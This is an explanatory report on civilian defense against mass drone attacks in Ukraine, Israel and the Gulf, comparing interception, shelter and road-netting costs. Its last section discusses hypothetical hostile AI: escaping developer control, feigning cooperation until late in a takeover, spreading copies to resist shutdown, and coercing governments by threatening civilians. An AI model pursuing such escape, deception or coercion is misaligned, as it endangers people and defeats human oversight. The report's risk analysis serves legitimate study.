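Allies can help by attacking launch sites as well as by shooting down drones. American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iranian launchers and the entrances to underground missile bases throughout the war, and their governments claimed to have cut Iran's missile fire by up to 90 percent, according to the Hindustan Times. Iran's drone launches fell as well. The UAE faced about 200 drones a day in the first four days. *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026) put the running total at 1,977 on March 31, and from then until the ceasefire the UAE faced only about 35 a day. Iran may have been saving some drones for later, but if the bombing explains much of the decline, it helped limit the heaviest pressure on the UAE's defenses to less than a week.

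Retaliation can also reduce an attacker's launches for a while. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. American airstrikes followed on February 2, and the militias launched fewer drones until Israeli attacks on Iranian targets provoked them to launch more, the Foreign Policy Research Institute reports.

Ukraine has no ally bombing Russian launchers, so it strikes Russia with its own drones. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* urges Western governments to give Ukraine more intelligence for attacks on missile launchers, factories and supply chains. Ukraine's deep strikes mean that Russia must now defend its whole territory too.

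### What the attackers wanted

Iran fired at American bases, oil and gas plants, airports and hotels in the Gulf, all in places the Gulf states already had reason to defend. Ukraine's drones in Russia mainly target refineries, arms factories and warehouses. Neither attacker sought out undefended villages, so neither case shows how well a population would fare against one that did. In the UAE, most people live in a few coastal cities close to Iran's targets, so the defenses for those targets also protected residents.

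Politics also changed the number of drones each country faced. According to ACLED, attacks on the UAE fell after it negotiated with Iran following the ceasefire, while Bahrain, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia are likely to stay the most exposed. Judged by the number of attacks, diplomacy may have been the UAE's most effective defense after April. Kuwait and Bahrain were still reporting drone attacks in mid-November, according to Gulf News' *US warplanes struck Iran missile site on Qeshm Island*.

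### Length of campaign

Iran's April 2024 attack lasted one night, the June 2025 war lasted 12 days, and the main period of attack on the UAE lasted 40 days. Russia has been launching Shaheds at Ukraine since 2022. At its October 2026 rate, Russia would launch as many drones in less than 12 days as the UAE faced in those 40.

Long campaigns wear down defenders by using up interceptors and tiring crews. They also give attackers time to learn, as Russia did when it switched to jet engines. Defenders learn too, and Ukraine's four years of practice are presumably why 201 Ukrainian military advisers went to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in March 2026. High interception rates over a few weeks may not predict rates in a campaign's second year.

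### What size explains

Complete coverage costs more in a larger country. In March 2026, the United States approved an $8.46 billion emergency package for the UAE, with THAAD, counter-drone systems and air-to-air missiles. That is about $100,000 per square kilometer. At the same rate, a package for Ukraine would cost $61 billion, almost as much as Ukraine's entire military spending in 2024.

Turning that advantage into a high interception rate depends on what a country buys. Qatar stopped 97 percent of Iran's missiles and 72 percent of its drones in the same six days. Qatar's territory, wealth and allies were the same for both, so the gap must come mostly from its weapons and radars, which presumably suited missiles better than low-flying drones. In early March, Kuwait stopped every missile but never engaged most drones, which supports the same explanation.

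Comparisons within one country show the effect of outside help more clearly than comparisons between countries, because the country's size stays the same. Ukraine's interception rate against ballistic missiles fell by 50 percentage points between March and July 2026, as the supply of Patriots dried up and Russia fired more missiles. Israel stopped nearly every drone from Iran on some nights, but single drones from Lebanon and Yemen got through on other days.

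Comparing these countries can't separate the effect of size from the effects of wealth and allied help. All the small states in the table are rich by world standards, and American forces help defend each of them. Ukraine and Russia are much larger and poorer, and no allied pilots shoot down drones for either. A small, poor country without allies might do as badly as any of these, but none has yet faced a mass drone attack of this kind.

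Saudi Arabia comes closest to a fair test because it is rich, has American help and is more than three times as large as Ukraine. Asianet Newsable calls the Saudi data incomplete, and counts of the drones launched at the country differ by 160. Iran's known targets there included oil installations, an air base and the American embassy district in Riyadh, so even an interception rate based on complete data would mostly measure how well the country defended those places.

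## Warning, shelter and other protection without interception

People outside a country's defended places can still survive an attack if they know it is coming and have somewhere solid to go. Passive defense doesn't bring down drones, but its cost depends on the number of people and buildings rather than the amount of land. An air defense site on the Great Plains costs as much as one in Chicago but covers only about 800 people, while a family shelter costs about the same in either place. Passive defense also reduces target substitution, because an attacker gains little by switching to another town that has shelters too.

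### Warning

Shelters are of little use without warnings, which protect nobody on their own. *Bevölkerungsschutz im bewaffneten Konflikt* (Schliesser, 2026), a comparison of four countries for ETH Zurich, reports that Ukraine sends alerts through sirens, phone apps and cell broadcast, which delivers a message to every phone near a chosen mast. Most people already own a phone, so the main expense is detecting the drones. The microphones Ukraine uses for this cost less than €50 million according to NATO, or at most a little over €1 per resident.

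People need enough warning to reach a shelter. Ukrainian building rules call for one within 300 to 500 meters, a walk of four to six minutes. In six minutes an ordinary Shahed flies 18 km and a jet-powered drone flies 60 km, so the jet has to be detected at least that far away. An older person who walks at 3 km/h needs ten minutes, which means detecting the jet at least 100 km away. Schliesser reports that in eastern Ukraine the warning is often too short for people to reach a shelter even at the standard distance. The German government told the Bundestag that it expects only a few minutes' warning of missiles or drones, much less than when Germany built its Cold War bunkers.

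### Safe rooms in Israel

Israel deals with short warning times by putting shelters inside homes. Since 1991 every new home has had to include a reinforced safe room (*mamad*), according to JNS's *After over 27,000 projectiles, Israeli authorities seek to improve protection gaps*. By March 2026 about half of Israelis and about a third of Tel Aviv residents had one, in a survey of 1,000 people reported in Myers-JDC-Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation “Roaring Lion”* (2026). Such a rule adds little to the cost of each new home, but this one took 35 years to reach about half the population.

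Some Israelis depend on shared shelters, and others have no shelter. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Compilation of Reports on Government Bodies' Handling of Emergency Situations* (2026) found that 3.2 million residents, or 33.6 percent, lacked standard protection in January 2025. Some of them have an older or improvised space, which is probably why only 13 percent of people in a survey said they had no protective space. About 11.7 percent of public shelters are unusable, according to Ynet's *One-third of Israelis lack adequate protection against missile attacks, report warns*. Israel has roughly 11,780 shelters, but only 30 usable ones are in Arab towns and villages, the news site Davar reports.

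Government funding has not closed the gap in protection near Israel's borders. The cabinet ordered NIS 3 billion for protecting the north between 2019 and 2024, but the government had paid out only about a quarter of that. It also offered grants to people living one to five kilometers from the northern border, but only 15 percent had used one to build a safe room. Families who take a grant still have to find a builder and put up with the work, possibly under fire.

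In the survey, 93 percent of people with a safe room in their apartment or a protected space on their floor said they always or usually go there when the siren sounds, compared with 50 to 81 percent in the other groups. Overall, 18 percent usually don't take shelter. Most people who sometimes stay out gave reasons to do with motivation or a low sense of risk, and about a third cited problems of access, such as stairs or distance. About 1 percent of people, and 2 percent of those with disabilities, said they had been hurt on the way badly enough to need treatment. Only a handful of respondents reported such injuries, but people make the same trip at every alarm.

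The number of lives that safe rooms save is harder to measure. In June 2025 Iranian missiles killed 33 civilians in Israel. Based on the military's interception rate, about 77 missiles got through, which is less than one death for every two missiles, even though each carried hundreds of kilograms of explosive into a densely populated country. Safe rooms probably explain part of the low toll, but some of the missiles must have hit open ground.

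### Shelter systems in Finland, Switzerland and Ukraine

Finland has required shelters under apartment blocks and offices since the 1950s, as Radio Canada International's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023) describes. The shelters have 4.8 million places, enough for 86 percent of the population. Schliesser gives estimates of €4.5 billion to €9 billion for the value of all the shelters, or €940 to €1,900 per place. A shelter adds only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a new building, and the owner pays it, so the program has never depended on a yearly vote in parliament.

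Switzerland comes closest to having a shelter place for everyone, with around nine million places, or about one per resident, according to The Swiss Times' *Babs Informs with New Brochure About Safe Spaces*. An owner who builds a home without a shelter pays CHF 1,400 per missing place, according to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*. This fee may be lower than the cost of building a place. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to modernise shelters amid global conflicts*, the cantons have about CHF 880 million from these fees left to renew old shelters.

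Ukraine inherited Soviet shelters that were meant mainly for workers in important factories. In its fifth year of full-scale war, it has shelter places for just under half its people, and many of those places are in cellars and underground garages. Some of these improvised shelters are dangerous. Buildings have collapsed onto people in cellars without an emergency exit, and rescuers may face a second strike while they dig. Since November 2023, construction rules have required shelters in new buildings.

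| Country | Places per 100 people | Where they mostly are | Time allowed to get them ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | About 100 | Basements of homes and public buildings | 5 days |
| Finland | 86 | Private buildings | 72 hours |
| Israel | 66 (standard protection) | Inside the home, for about half of people | None for a safe room |
| Ukraine | Just under 50 | Cellars, garages, public shelters | Already in use |

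The last column matters a lot for drones. Finland and Switzerland planned for a war that would follow days of rising tension, and they let owners use shelters as storerooms or playrooms until then. If a mass drone attack came without that buildup, many shelters would still be full of furniture. An unprepared concrete room is still much safer than an apartment, but a few shelters may not work. A Finnish study of 245 inspection records found a small number of shelters that owners could not have repaired within 72 hours, for example because of a broken sewer valve, according to IEU Monitoring (2025).

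### A place for everyone, set against air defense

Germany would have to build its shelter system almost from nothing. Its remaining 579 public shelters could hold 478,000 people, 0.56 percent of the population, and none is ready for use. According to DW's *Germany plans new war bunkers*, a leaked government report estimated that protecting everyone would take 210,100 more bunkers, 25 years and €140.2 billion, or about €1,650 ($1,900) per person.

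This cost estimate may be too low. In *Die deutsche Schutzraumstrategie* (Gebbeken, 2025), the engineer Norbert Gebbeken estimates €2,000 for a simple shelter place and €10,000 for a good one, or €200 billion to €800 billion in total.

Governments seldom publish a single yearly figure for air defense, so the table compares the cost of shelters with the cost of air defense cover without gaps. It assumes that each air defense site covers a 10 km radius and costs $26 million, a figure derived from CBO's base defense. For shelters, it uses the German price per place for every country.

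| Country | Shelter for everyone, paid once | Air defense cover, every year | Years of cover that would pay for the shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | $19 billion | $2.2 billion | 8.6 |
| Germany | $160 billion | $36 billion | 4.5 |
| UAE | $21 billion | $8.4 billion | 2.5 |
| Ukraine | $76 billion | $60 billion | 1.3 |
| Contiguous United States | $630 billion | $820 billion | 0.8 |
| Finland | $11 billion | $30 billion | 0.4 |

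The last column depends only on how crowded a country is. Shelter costs $1,900 per person once, and air defense cover costs about $100,000 per person per year divided by the population density ρ, so:

years of cover = 1,900 × ρ / 100,000

A shelter can last 40 years or more if its owner renews the ventilation, while air defense equipment lasts four or five. Over 40 years, air defense for all of Germany would cost about nine times as much as shelters for everyone in it. Shelters have the greatest cost advantage where people are most spread out. For the 17 million Americans on the most sparsely populated land, shelters would cost about $32 billion, compared with $530 billion a year for air defense. The two cost about the same over 40 years at about 2,300 people per km², the average density of the New York urban area, including its suburbs. In more crowded places, such as New York City itself,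 air defense costs less per person than shelters.

One air-defense site per circle would be overwhelmed in a mass attack, so effective air defense would cost more than the table shows. But shelters don't protect the homes, power stations and hospitals above them. They also take much longer to provide, since no country can build 210,100 bunkers after a war starts. €140.2 billion would buy about 23,000 Patriot interceptors at the $7 million that the Hindustan Times gives for the latest export version. Delivering them at last year's rate would take 37 years.

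Germany has chosen a cheaper approach. In May 2026 its cabinet approved €10 billion for civil protection until 2029, and it plans to use garages, tunnels and subway stations as shelters, according to Defence24's *Germany eyes garages, tunnels and subways as shelters* (2026). The budget is about €120 per person and must also cover rescue equipment and warning systems. Schliesser reports that Poland aims to have shelter places for 50 percent of city dwellers and 25 percent of rural people by 2030. The rural target is lower even though shelters suit the countryside well.

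### Nets over roads

Near the front, the danger comes from small drones that attack vehicles 15 to 30 km behind the line, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road* (2026). Ukraine hangs nets over and beside the roads to catch the drones' propellers, but the nets don't stop Shaheds or glide bombs. The first such corridor in Kharkiv is 6.5 km long and 7 m high, according to UA.News' *Anti-drone nets have already been installed along more than 1,640 km* (2026).

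Netting a road costs roughly $40,000 per kilometer in Kherson region, a regional official said in Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* (2026). The total depends on the length of road covered, so netting costs more per person where people are spread out. Netting ten kilometers of road costs $400 per person for a village of 1,000 and $20 per person for a town of 20,000. Netting all of Ukraine's roughly 170,000 km of public roads would cost about $7 billion, or at least $170 per resident, before repairs.

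In February 2026 crews added 125 km of netting and had to restore another 55 km. That month the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced another 1.6 billion hryvnias ($37 million) in *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection*. That is enough for about 900 km at the Kherson price. By the end of October crews had installed 1,640 km in 2026, about 40 percent of the 4,000 km planned, and in October they added less than 3 km a day. The total since April 2025 had passed 2,200 km by mid-November, according to UNN's *More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection has been installed* (2026).

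These updates give the kilometers of road netted, not the number of drones stopped, so the best evidence that netting works is that Ukraine keeps paying for it. A strategy running to 2028 now makes netting a national standard (Mukhina 2026, *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*). The army chooses which roads to net mainly to keep its supplies moving, and civilians benefit where they use the same roads.

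### Hardening and spare parts

Builders in Zaporizhzhia region have finished more than 80 percent of the nets, stone-filled cages and concrete structures planned around critical facilities, according to UA.News. The cages and concrete protect against fragments and near misses, and some may stop a small drone. Walling in a substation costs the same whether it powers 10,000 homes or 100,000, so this protection costs least per person in cities.

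Israel's health ministry estimates that closing the gaps in hospital protection would cost nearly NIS 5 billion, or about NIS 500 per resident of the country. In long-term care hospitals, fewer than a third of beds are in protected space or can be moved to it. Soroka Hospital, in the south, took a direct hit in June 2025.

Spare parts determine how long damage lasts, though they don't prevent it. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine describes the power and water cuts of October 2026 as temporary, which means that repair crews had the parts to restore at least some supply. According to the Hindustan Times, Ukraine has only two options left while it lacks interceptors for ballistic missiles. One is hardening, concealment and a stock of spares, and the other is striking the missiles' factories and launchers.

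### Moving people away

Distance protects people well against short-range drones. Someone who moves from 10 km to 60 km behind the front is out of reach of most of them, though a Shahed can still fly that far.

Many people refuse to leave. According to Schliesser, Ukrainians stay near the front because they fear losing their homes, have no transport or don't want to abandon their animals, and many of them are poor. In one Ukrainian study, willingness to leave was low even in acute danger and rose only when someone came in person with a concrete offer of transport. Evacuation can also do harm. After the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, long displacement in some cases took more years of life than it saved, partly through stress, alcoholism and suicide.

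Evacuees also need somewhere to live. German planners aim to be able to house 1 percent of the population, a figure based on a nuclear accident. Germany is testing a mobile camp for 5,000 people that takes two to three days to set up and burns about 50,000 liters of diesel a day for power and heat, or 10 liters per person. Housing 1 percent of Germans this way would take about 170 camps, but the original plan was for up to ten. Evacuation can therefore empty a strip of land along a front, but it can't protect a country that is under attack everywhere.

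### What runs out first

Most shelter plans assume short stays. Gebbeken expects people to stay for up to a few hours. The Swiss authorities say that stays of weeks are technically possible but plan for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days. Sweden, which has about seven million places, designs its shelters for continuous stays of at least three days and provides no food, according to MCF's *Good to know about civil defence shelters*.

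Swiss households are advised to keep nine liters of water per person and a week's food. At three liters a day, the water would run out after three days, before the food. Heat in a crowded shelter can become dangerous sooner, because a resting person gives off about 100 watts and fifty people warm a small room as much as two or three electric heaters. Finnish shelters have ventilation but no cooling, and according to a recent doctoral thesis, long stays in hot weather could become critical for vulnerable people.

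Power, water and food supplies also need people at work. When a city of three million shelters for an hour, it loses three million person-hours, including those of the electricians, bakers and nurses whom everyone else depends on. If the workers who run the water pumps stay in shelters, the taps run dry. Ukraine runs thousands of heated public points with emergency power to help people through blackouts, and these depend on workers going out to supply them.

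In Ukraine, however, people's willingness to shelter has been a tighter limit than water or food. Ukrainian civil defense officials told Schliesser that it has fallen as the war has gone on. Some people have got used to the danger, or think the walk and the risk of being buried are worse than staying in bed. Others find it impractical to spend so many hours in cellars that are cold, wet and badly ventilated in winter. In the five days to September 1, 2026, drones or missiles struck Kyiv almost hourly, and anyone who followed every alarm would have spent most of that time underground. In early December, after three days of nearly continuous daytime attacks, the UN mission said that drones, missiles and bombs had killed people inside their apartments, while shopping and while traveling, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

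Shelters protect far fewer people in a long campaign than in a single raid. The share of people under cover is roughly the share who have a shelter place, times the share of those who go to it, times the share of those who arrive in time. If each of these is 90 percent, 73 percent of people are under cover. If months of alarms cut the share who go to 40 percent, only 32 percent are under cover, and building enough shelters for everyone would raise that to only 36 percent.

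### Drones that wait

Sheltering also depends on the attack ending. A Shahed explodes once, and the authorities can then tell people to come out. In Israel, 64 percent of people wait for that official message. A short-range drone with a camera can stay in the air and search for people, and another can replace it when its battery runs low. Russian forces use 2,500 to 2,700 drones a week in Kherson region, according to Euromaidan Press, or about one every four minutes. Most are probably aimed at soldiers, but officials could hardly tell residents when it would be safe to fetch water.

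Under those conditions a shelter protects people only while they stay inside, and they have to come out within days. Larger shared shelters can hold more supplies, but they put many people in one place. Shelters generally can't withstand a direct hit from a heavy weapon, as the bombing of the school shelter in Komyshuvakha showed. Schliesser reports the same concern about Ukraine's new underground schools and suggests dividing large shelters into compartments, so that one hit doesn't kill everyone inside. Many small shelters spread the risk better, but each needs its own water, toilet and ventilation, and someone has to bring supplies to each one.

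## What undefended populations would mean against a hostile AI

A hostile AI with its own drones is hypothetical. Governments and armed groups have launched every mass drone attack so far. As of late 2026, AI systems can carry out long computer tasks with little help, and some have shown a capacity for scheming and deception, as RAND scientist Michael Vermeer notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Most small drones still have a human pilot and use software only for the last stretch of the flight, according to Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety.

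People who worry about such an attacker reason roughly as follows:

1. Most people live where no air defense could protect them from a mass drone attack.
2. Governments accept this partly because they can retaliate, which deters attackers.
3. A hostile AI may have nothing that retaliation can threaten.
4. It could therefore strike soft targets and avoid armies.

Few would dispute that most people lack protection from drones, since no large country has bought gapless cover and even Ukraine's defense lets many through. Undefended people are easy to attack, but killing a large share of them would still take an enormous number of drones. Most drones damage one building or hurt a few people, and in October 2026 Russia launched dozens of long-range weapons at Ukraine for each person those weapons killed.

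### Retaliation and the ABM Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to build a missile defense of its whole territory. Each could keep two defended sites, which a protocol cut to one in 1974. They agreed to leave most of their people exposed because peace between them depended on the threat of retaliation. If one side could shield its cities, it might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. The other side would then build more missiles to restore its threat.

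The physicist Anthony Aguirre repeated this reasoning after the treaty ended. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, an essay on autonomous weapons, he writes that very effective missile defenses could undermine a nuclear balance that depends on each side being able to destroy the other.

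The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty kept the country from protecting its people against terrorists and rogue states, and he did not trust the threat of retaliation to stop them. So the fear of an enemy that can't be deterred predates the fear of hostile AI and has already changed American policy once.

Deterrence explains much less about why populations are undefended against drones. No treaty forbids a nationwide drone defense, and governments lack one mainly because it costs too much. Retaliation has also been a poor way to stop drone attacks. Neither Ukraine's strikes on Russia nor the American and Israeli bombing of Iran ended the launches, and American airstrikes in February 2024 quieted militias in the Middle East only for a while.

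Deaths have stayed comparatively low largely because Russia and Iran aimed most of their long-range weapons at targets such as energy and transport. Fear of a wider war may also have restrained them, but nobody can measure how much. An attacker that wanted to kill as many civilians as possible would be more dangerous than either, even if it feared retaliation. What a hostile AI might be trying to do is therefore a stronger reason for worry than the loss of deterrence.

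The treaty's logic gives no reason to leave people exposed to an AI, either. A country that shielded its villages from short-range drones would not weaken any rival's nuclear missiles.

### What humans could hold at risk

An AI has no cities or voters to lose, but it runs on hardware. The most capable systems need data centers, which need electricity and cooling. An AI that fought with drones would also need factories and a steady supply of parts. Most of these are large and hard to hide, so governments could threaten to destroy them.

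Turchin and Denkenberger write in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that if an AI escaped its developers' control, people would probably try to stop it by shutting down the internet, turning off electricity around the world or even launching nuclear strikes. They add that an AI capable of escaping would probably be prepared for this.

A threat against data centers deters an AI only if the AI needs to keep them. It probably would, since almost any goal is easier to pursue with working computers, and Turchin and Denkenberger describe a newly escaped AI as having to fight for its survival. But if copies of the same AI are stored in twenty places, destroying one of them only slows it somewhat, whereas people killed in a bombed city cannot be restored from a copy. The threat would therefore be a stronger deterrent to an AI that could run in only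 a few places.

Deterrence also requires a rival to believe that it won't be struck if it doesn't attack. People who discovered a hostile AI would want to shut it down even if it hadn't attacked anyone, and a capable AI could predict that. If it expects to lose its data centers whatever it does, the threat of retaliation gives it no reason to hold back and may even give it a reason to act first.

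Following through on the threat would also hurt people. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers use the same power grids and often the same data centers. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that as industries come to depend on computers, turning the computers off will leave people without food, heating and medicine. A government might still carry out the threat, but an AI could reasonably doubt that it would.

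Threatening a hostile AI's machines is a shaky way to deter it, but destroying them could be a good way to fight it, since a ruined factory can't build drones whatever its owner wants. It is unclear how well this would work, because Ukraine's strikes on Russian arms plants have not stopped Russia's mass launches. It is also unclear how much defenders' own AI would help, though Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an escaped AI's owners could send a copy of it after the original.

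The AI's dependence on people may restrain it more than any threat. People run the power stations, mine the metals and repair the chip factories. Until the AI had robots that could do this work, killing the workers would also shut it down. Vermeer lists the ability to operate without human support among the things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. This dependence protects people only while the AI needs them, and it gives engineers more protection than villagers.

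### Would it avoid armies?

An AI with nothing to fear from retaliation could send its drones wherever defenses were absent, making most of the defenders' equipment useless. But if it killed civilians and avoided armies, it would leave intact the main danger to its own machines. Those armies could then attack its data centers and factories, with far more public support than before.

Striking only soft targets therefore makes sense if the AI's machines are already out of human reach, or if the AI uses the threat of more civilian deaths to keep armies from attacking. In the second case, the undefended population would be hostages, much as Soviet and American cities were under the ABM Treaty, except that only one side would have hostages.

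The best-known accounts of an AI takeover rely little on attacking undefended towns. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems wouldn't have to be far smarter than people to defeat humanity. Whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run hundreds of millions of copies of it. The copies could acquire money, recruit human allies and set themselves up somewhere safe from interference.

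In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the American and Chinese governments give AI systems ever more control over factories and weapons because each fears falling behind the other. In the darker of its two endings, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones only against the few survivors.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that cooperates with its owners until late in a takeover doesn't have to spend resources on hiding and fighting. If it gained control that way, air defenses might be among the systems it controlled, and having a battery near a village would make little difference. These are scenarios rather than evidence, and each depends on people failing to notice or act for a long time. But they show that an open drone war against civilians is one of the less convenient ways for a capable AI to take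 over. An AI would be more likely to try it if it were weaker or had run out of time.

### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

The public debate about small drones as weapons of mass killing goes back to *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film that the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released in November 2017. In the film, swarms of tiny drones recognize and kill political opponents. Russell and the institute wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and activists showed the film at a United Nations meeting on the subject that month.

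Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons expert at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied in December. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he says the film works as propaganda, fails as an argument for a ban, and is "very much science fiction." Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he thought the story needed: governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, there would be no effective defense against them, governments would be unable to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists would be able to launch large, coordinated attacks. He called these assumptions "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful."

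*The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes the response that the film's supporters gave a few weeks later. Autonomous weapons don't need a person to supervise each one, so a small group could launch essentially unlimited numbers. The supporters called this an inescapable consequence of autonomy. They pointed out that manufacturers were already mass-producing one small lethal drone, the Switchblade. They also doubted that defenses could protect wide areas.

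Most of Scharre's objections concern human institutions, such as whether governments would build these weapons and whether terrorists could organize. They are less reassuring about an AI that already commands drones, because it would not need to recruit or train anyone. His point about defenses still applies, but there the two sides were partly addressing different questions, since a defense can work well around a stadium and still be unaffordable for a country.

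Aguirre, developing the supporters' point about numbers, defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person cause many deaths without an army or a similar organization. Deaths from guns and tanks rise roughly in line with the number of people fighting, whereas deaths from autonomous drones could rise with the number of drones. A hostile AI is the extreme case by this standard, because it would have no soldiers who could refuse an order, leak a plan or desert.

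He also estimates that mass production might bring the price of a small drone down to $100. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the cost, an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He considers that about as cost-effective as a nuclear warhead and far cheaper to develop.

### Limits on numbers

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years.

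They think that, in a narrow comparison, drone swarms might look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American nuclear bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. But drones may be easier to get, because making them depends less on tightly controlled materials such as uranium.

Production could also limit an attack. Making drones tiny so that millions can be built reduces the harm each can do, because the smallest drones can't carry much or fly far. For larger drones, Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defense information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. They think a terrorist group would struggle to reach a global scale or to prepare such an attack undetected.

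They acknowledge that a motivated government could expand production quickly and that mass production could cut prices. In 2020 the U.S. Navy discussed how to handle "super swarms" of up to a million drones. If the whole commercial drone industry, which sold about five million consumer drones in 2020, switched to weapons, attacks as large as their definition requires could become feasible. They also quote the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima or Nagasaki, but not that of most modern nuclear weapons.

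### What the wars since 2022 have changed

Almost all of these arguments predate the mass use of drones in Ukraine and the Gulf, so some of them can now be checked.

| Claim | What has happened since 2022 | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Governments won't mass-produce small lethal drones to kill civilians (Scharre) | Russia and Ukraine use them in huge numbers, mostly against soldiers, but Russian operators have also hunted civilians around Kherson | Weakened |
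| Effective defenses exist (Scharre) | Ukraine stops about nine in ten propeller-driven Shaheds, but has no nationwide defense against short-range drones | Strengthened for defended places, weakened for populations |
| Governments can keep military weapons from terrorists (Scharre) | Iran's allies in Lebanon and Yemen have killed people in Israel with long-range drones | Weakened |
| Terrorists can't launch large, coordinated attacks (Scharre) | Ukraine's security service, an arm of a state, carried out Operation Spider's Web | Not yet refuted |
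| A few people can launch unlimited numbers (Aguirre) | Most small drones still need a pilot | Unproven |
| Production will limit attacks (Maas and colleagues) | Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025 | Weakened |

The production estimate is the most outdated. Janes was probably counting larger, reusable aircraft, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from Ukraine. Even so, Ukraine's forces neutralized more than 43,000 short-range drones in October 2026 alone. Governments at war expanded production far beyond the peacetime forecast, as Maas and colleagues had said a motivated state might.

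Aguirre's price, however, looks too low. Choussat gives about $500 for the small drones now in use, and says that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets. At that price and failure rate, Aguirre's $40 million becomes $400 million, even if each drone that arrives kills someone. The number of drones used is also a poor predictor of deaths. In Kherson region, Russia uses thousands a month, most of them probably against soldiers, and six civilians died there in October 2026, a month with a local cease-fire.

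Autonomy has come more slowly than the film's supporters expected. In January 2026, Bateman and Feldstein were still asking in *Every War Is Now a Drone War* why full autonomy had not appeared. Choussat attributes the delay to the need for battlefield drones to tell friend from enemy and cope with decoys and camouflage. An attacker that didn't care whom it hit would need much less. Choussat thinks ethics and other military priorities hold such weapons back more than engineering does.

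If he is right, the slow arrival of autonomy in Ukraine is weak evidence of how soon a hostile AI could use it, because the AI would not share the armies' reasons for waiting. But he bases this on separate abilities that work in demonstrations, and he acknowledges that combining them remains a barrier. His claims about defenses are the hardest to dispute. He says defenses can work well locally but don't cover enough ground, especially in cities, and that defenders have to install them in advance, which gives an attacker time to plan around them. Both points fit what happened in Ukraine and the Gulf.

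### Coercing governments

The three things a hostile AI might want to do to people require very different numbers of drones. Forcing governments to obey takes the fewest, and undefended targets help the AI most with that goal.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to a 2025 RAND report on extinction, the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Instead, they show enough strength that people stop resisting. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender.

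The Dutch surrender is a weaker example than it looks. The German army had already been fighting its way into the country for four days and threatened to bomb Utrecht next, so the Dutch expected to lose anyway. In Ukraine, the UN verified 5,084 civilian deaths in the first ten months of 2025 and the first ten months of 2026 combined. That is about 0.01 percent of the population, almost the same share as in the Netherlands, and the government has not surrendered. People seem able to endure a great deal when they think giving in would be worse.

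Whether a threatened country gives in depends heavily on what the attacker demands. Ukrainians believe that surrender would cost them their country. An AI might ask for something much smaller, such as leaving one data center running. The UAE negotiated with Iran after the April 2026 ceasefire, and attacks on it fell, according to ACLED. A government that would never surrender might well accept a quiet arrangement like that, and later agree to more.

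A hostile AI could easily threaten an undefended population with a drone attack. Because the AI could choose where to strike, a government would need a separate stock of interceptors nearly everywhere before it could dismiss the threat. The government would also have to prepare for drones launched inside its borders.

But coercion takes more than the ability to hurt people. The AI would have to convince governments that it would stop if they obeyed, and they would have little reason to trust it. It would also face nearly 200 governments. If one gave in and another bombed the AI's data centers, the first would have gained nothing, and the AI would have to decide whom to punish. Countries could make themselves much harder to coerce by cooperating, but they would be easier to coerce if each hoped another would act.

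### Breaking a society's ability to function

An attacker needs more drones to stop a country from feeding, heating and governing itself than to frighten its leaders. Undefended homes matter less in the first kind of attack, where the weak points are the supply lines that run outside defended cities.

The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where the state still functions and trains and hospitals run despite years of attacks on the energy system and the nationwide power cuts of October 2026. But Ukraine has had money and spare parts from abroad, and an attack on every country at once would leave nobody to send them.

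Choussat expects autonomous drones to be worse than anything Ukraine's rear areas have seen. He argues that if drones stayed in a city and waited for people, survivors could not go out for food or medical help, and the whole city would resemble the front line. This is a serious possibility because people can shelter for only a limited time. Kherson is the closest real case, and people still live there.

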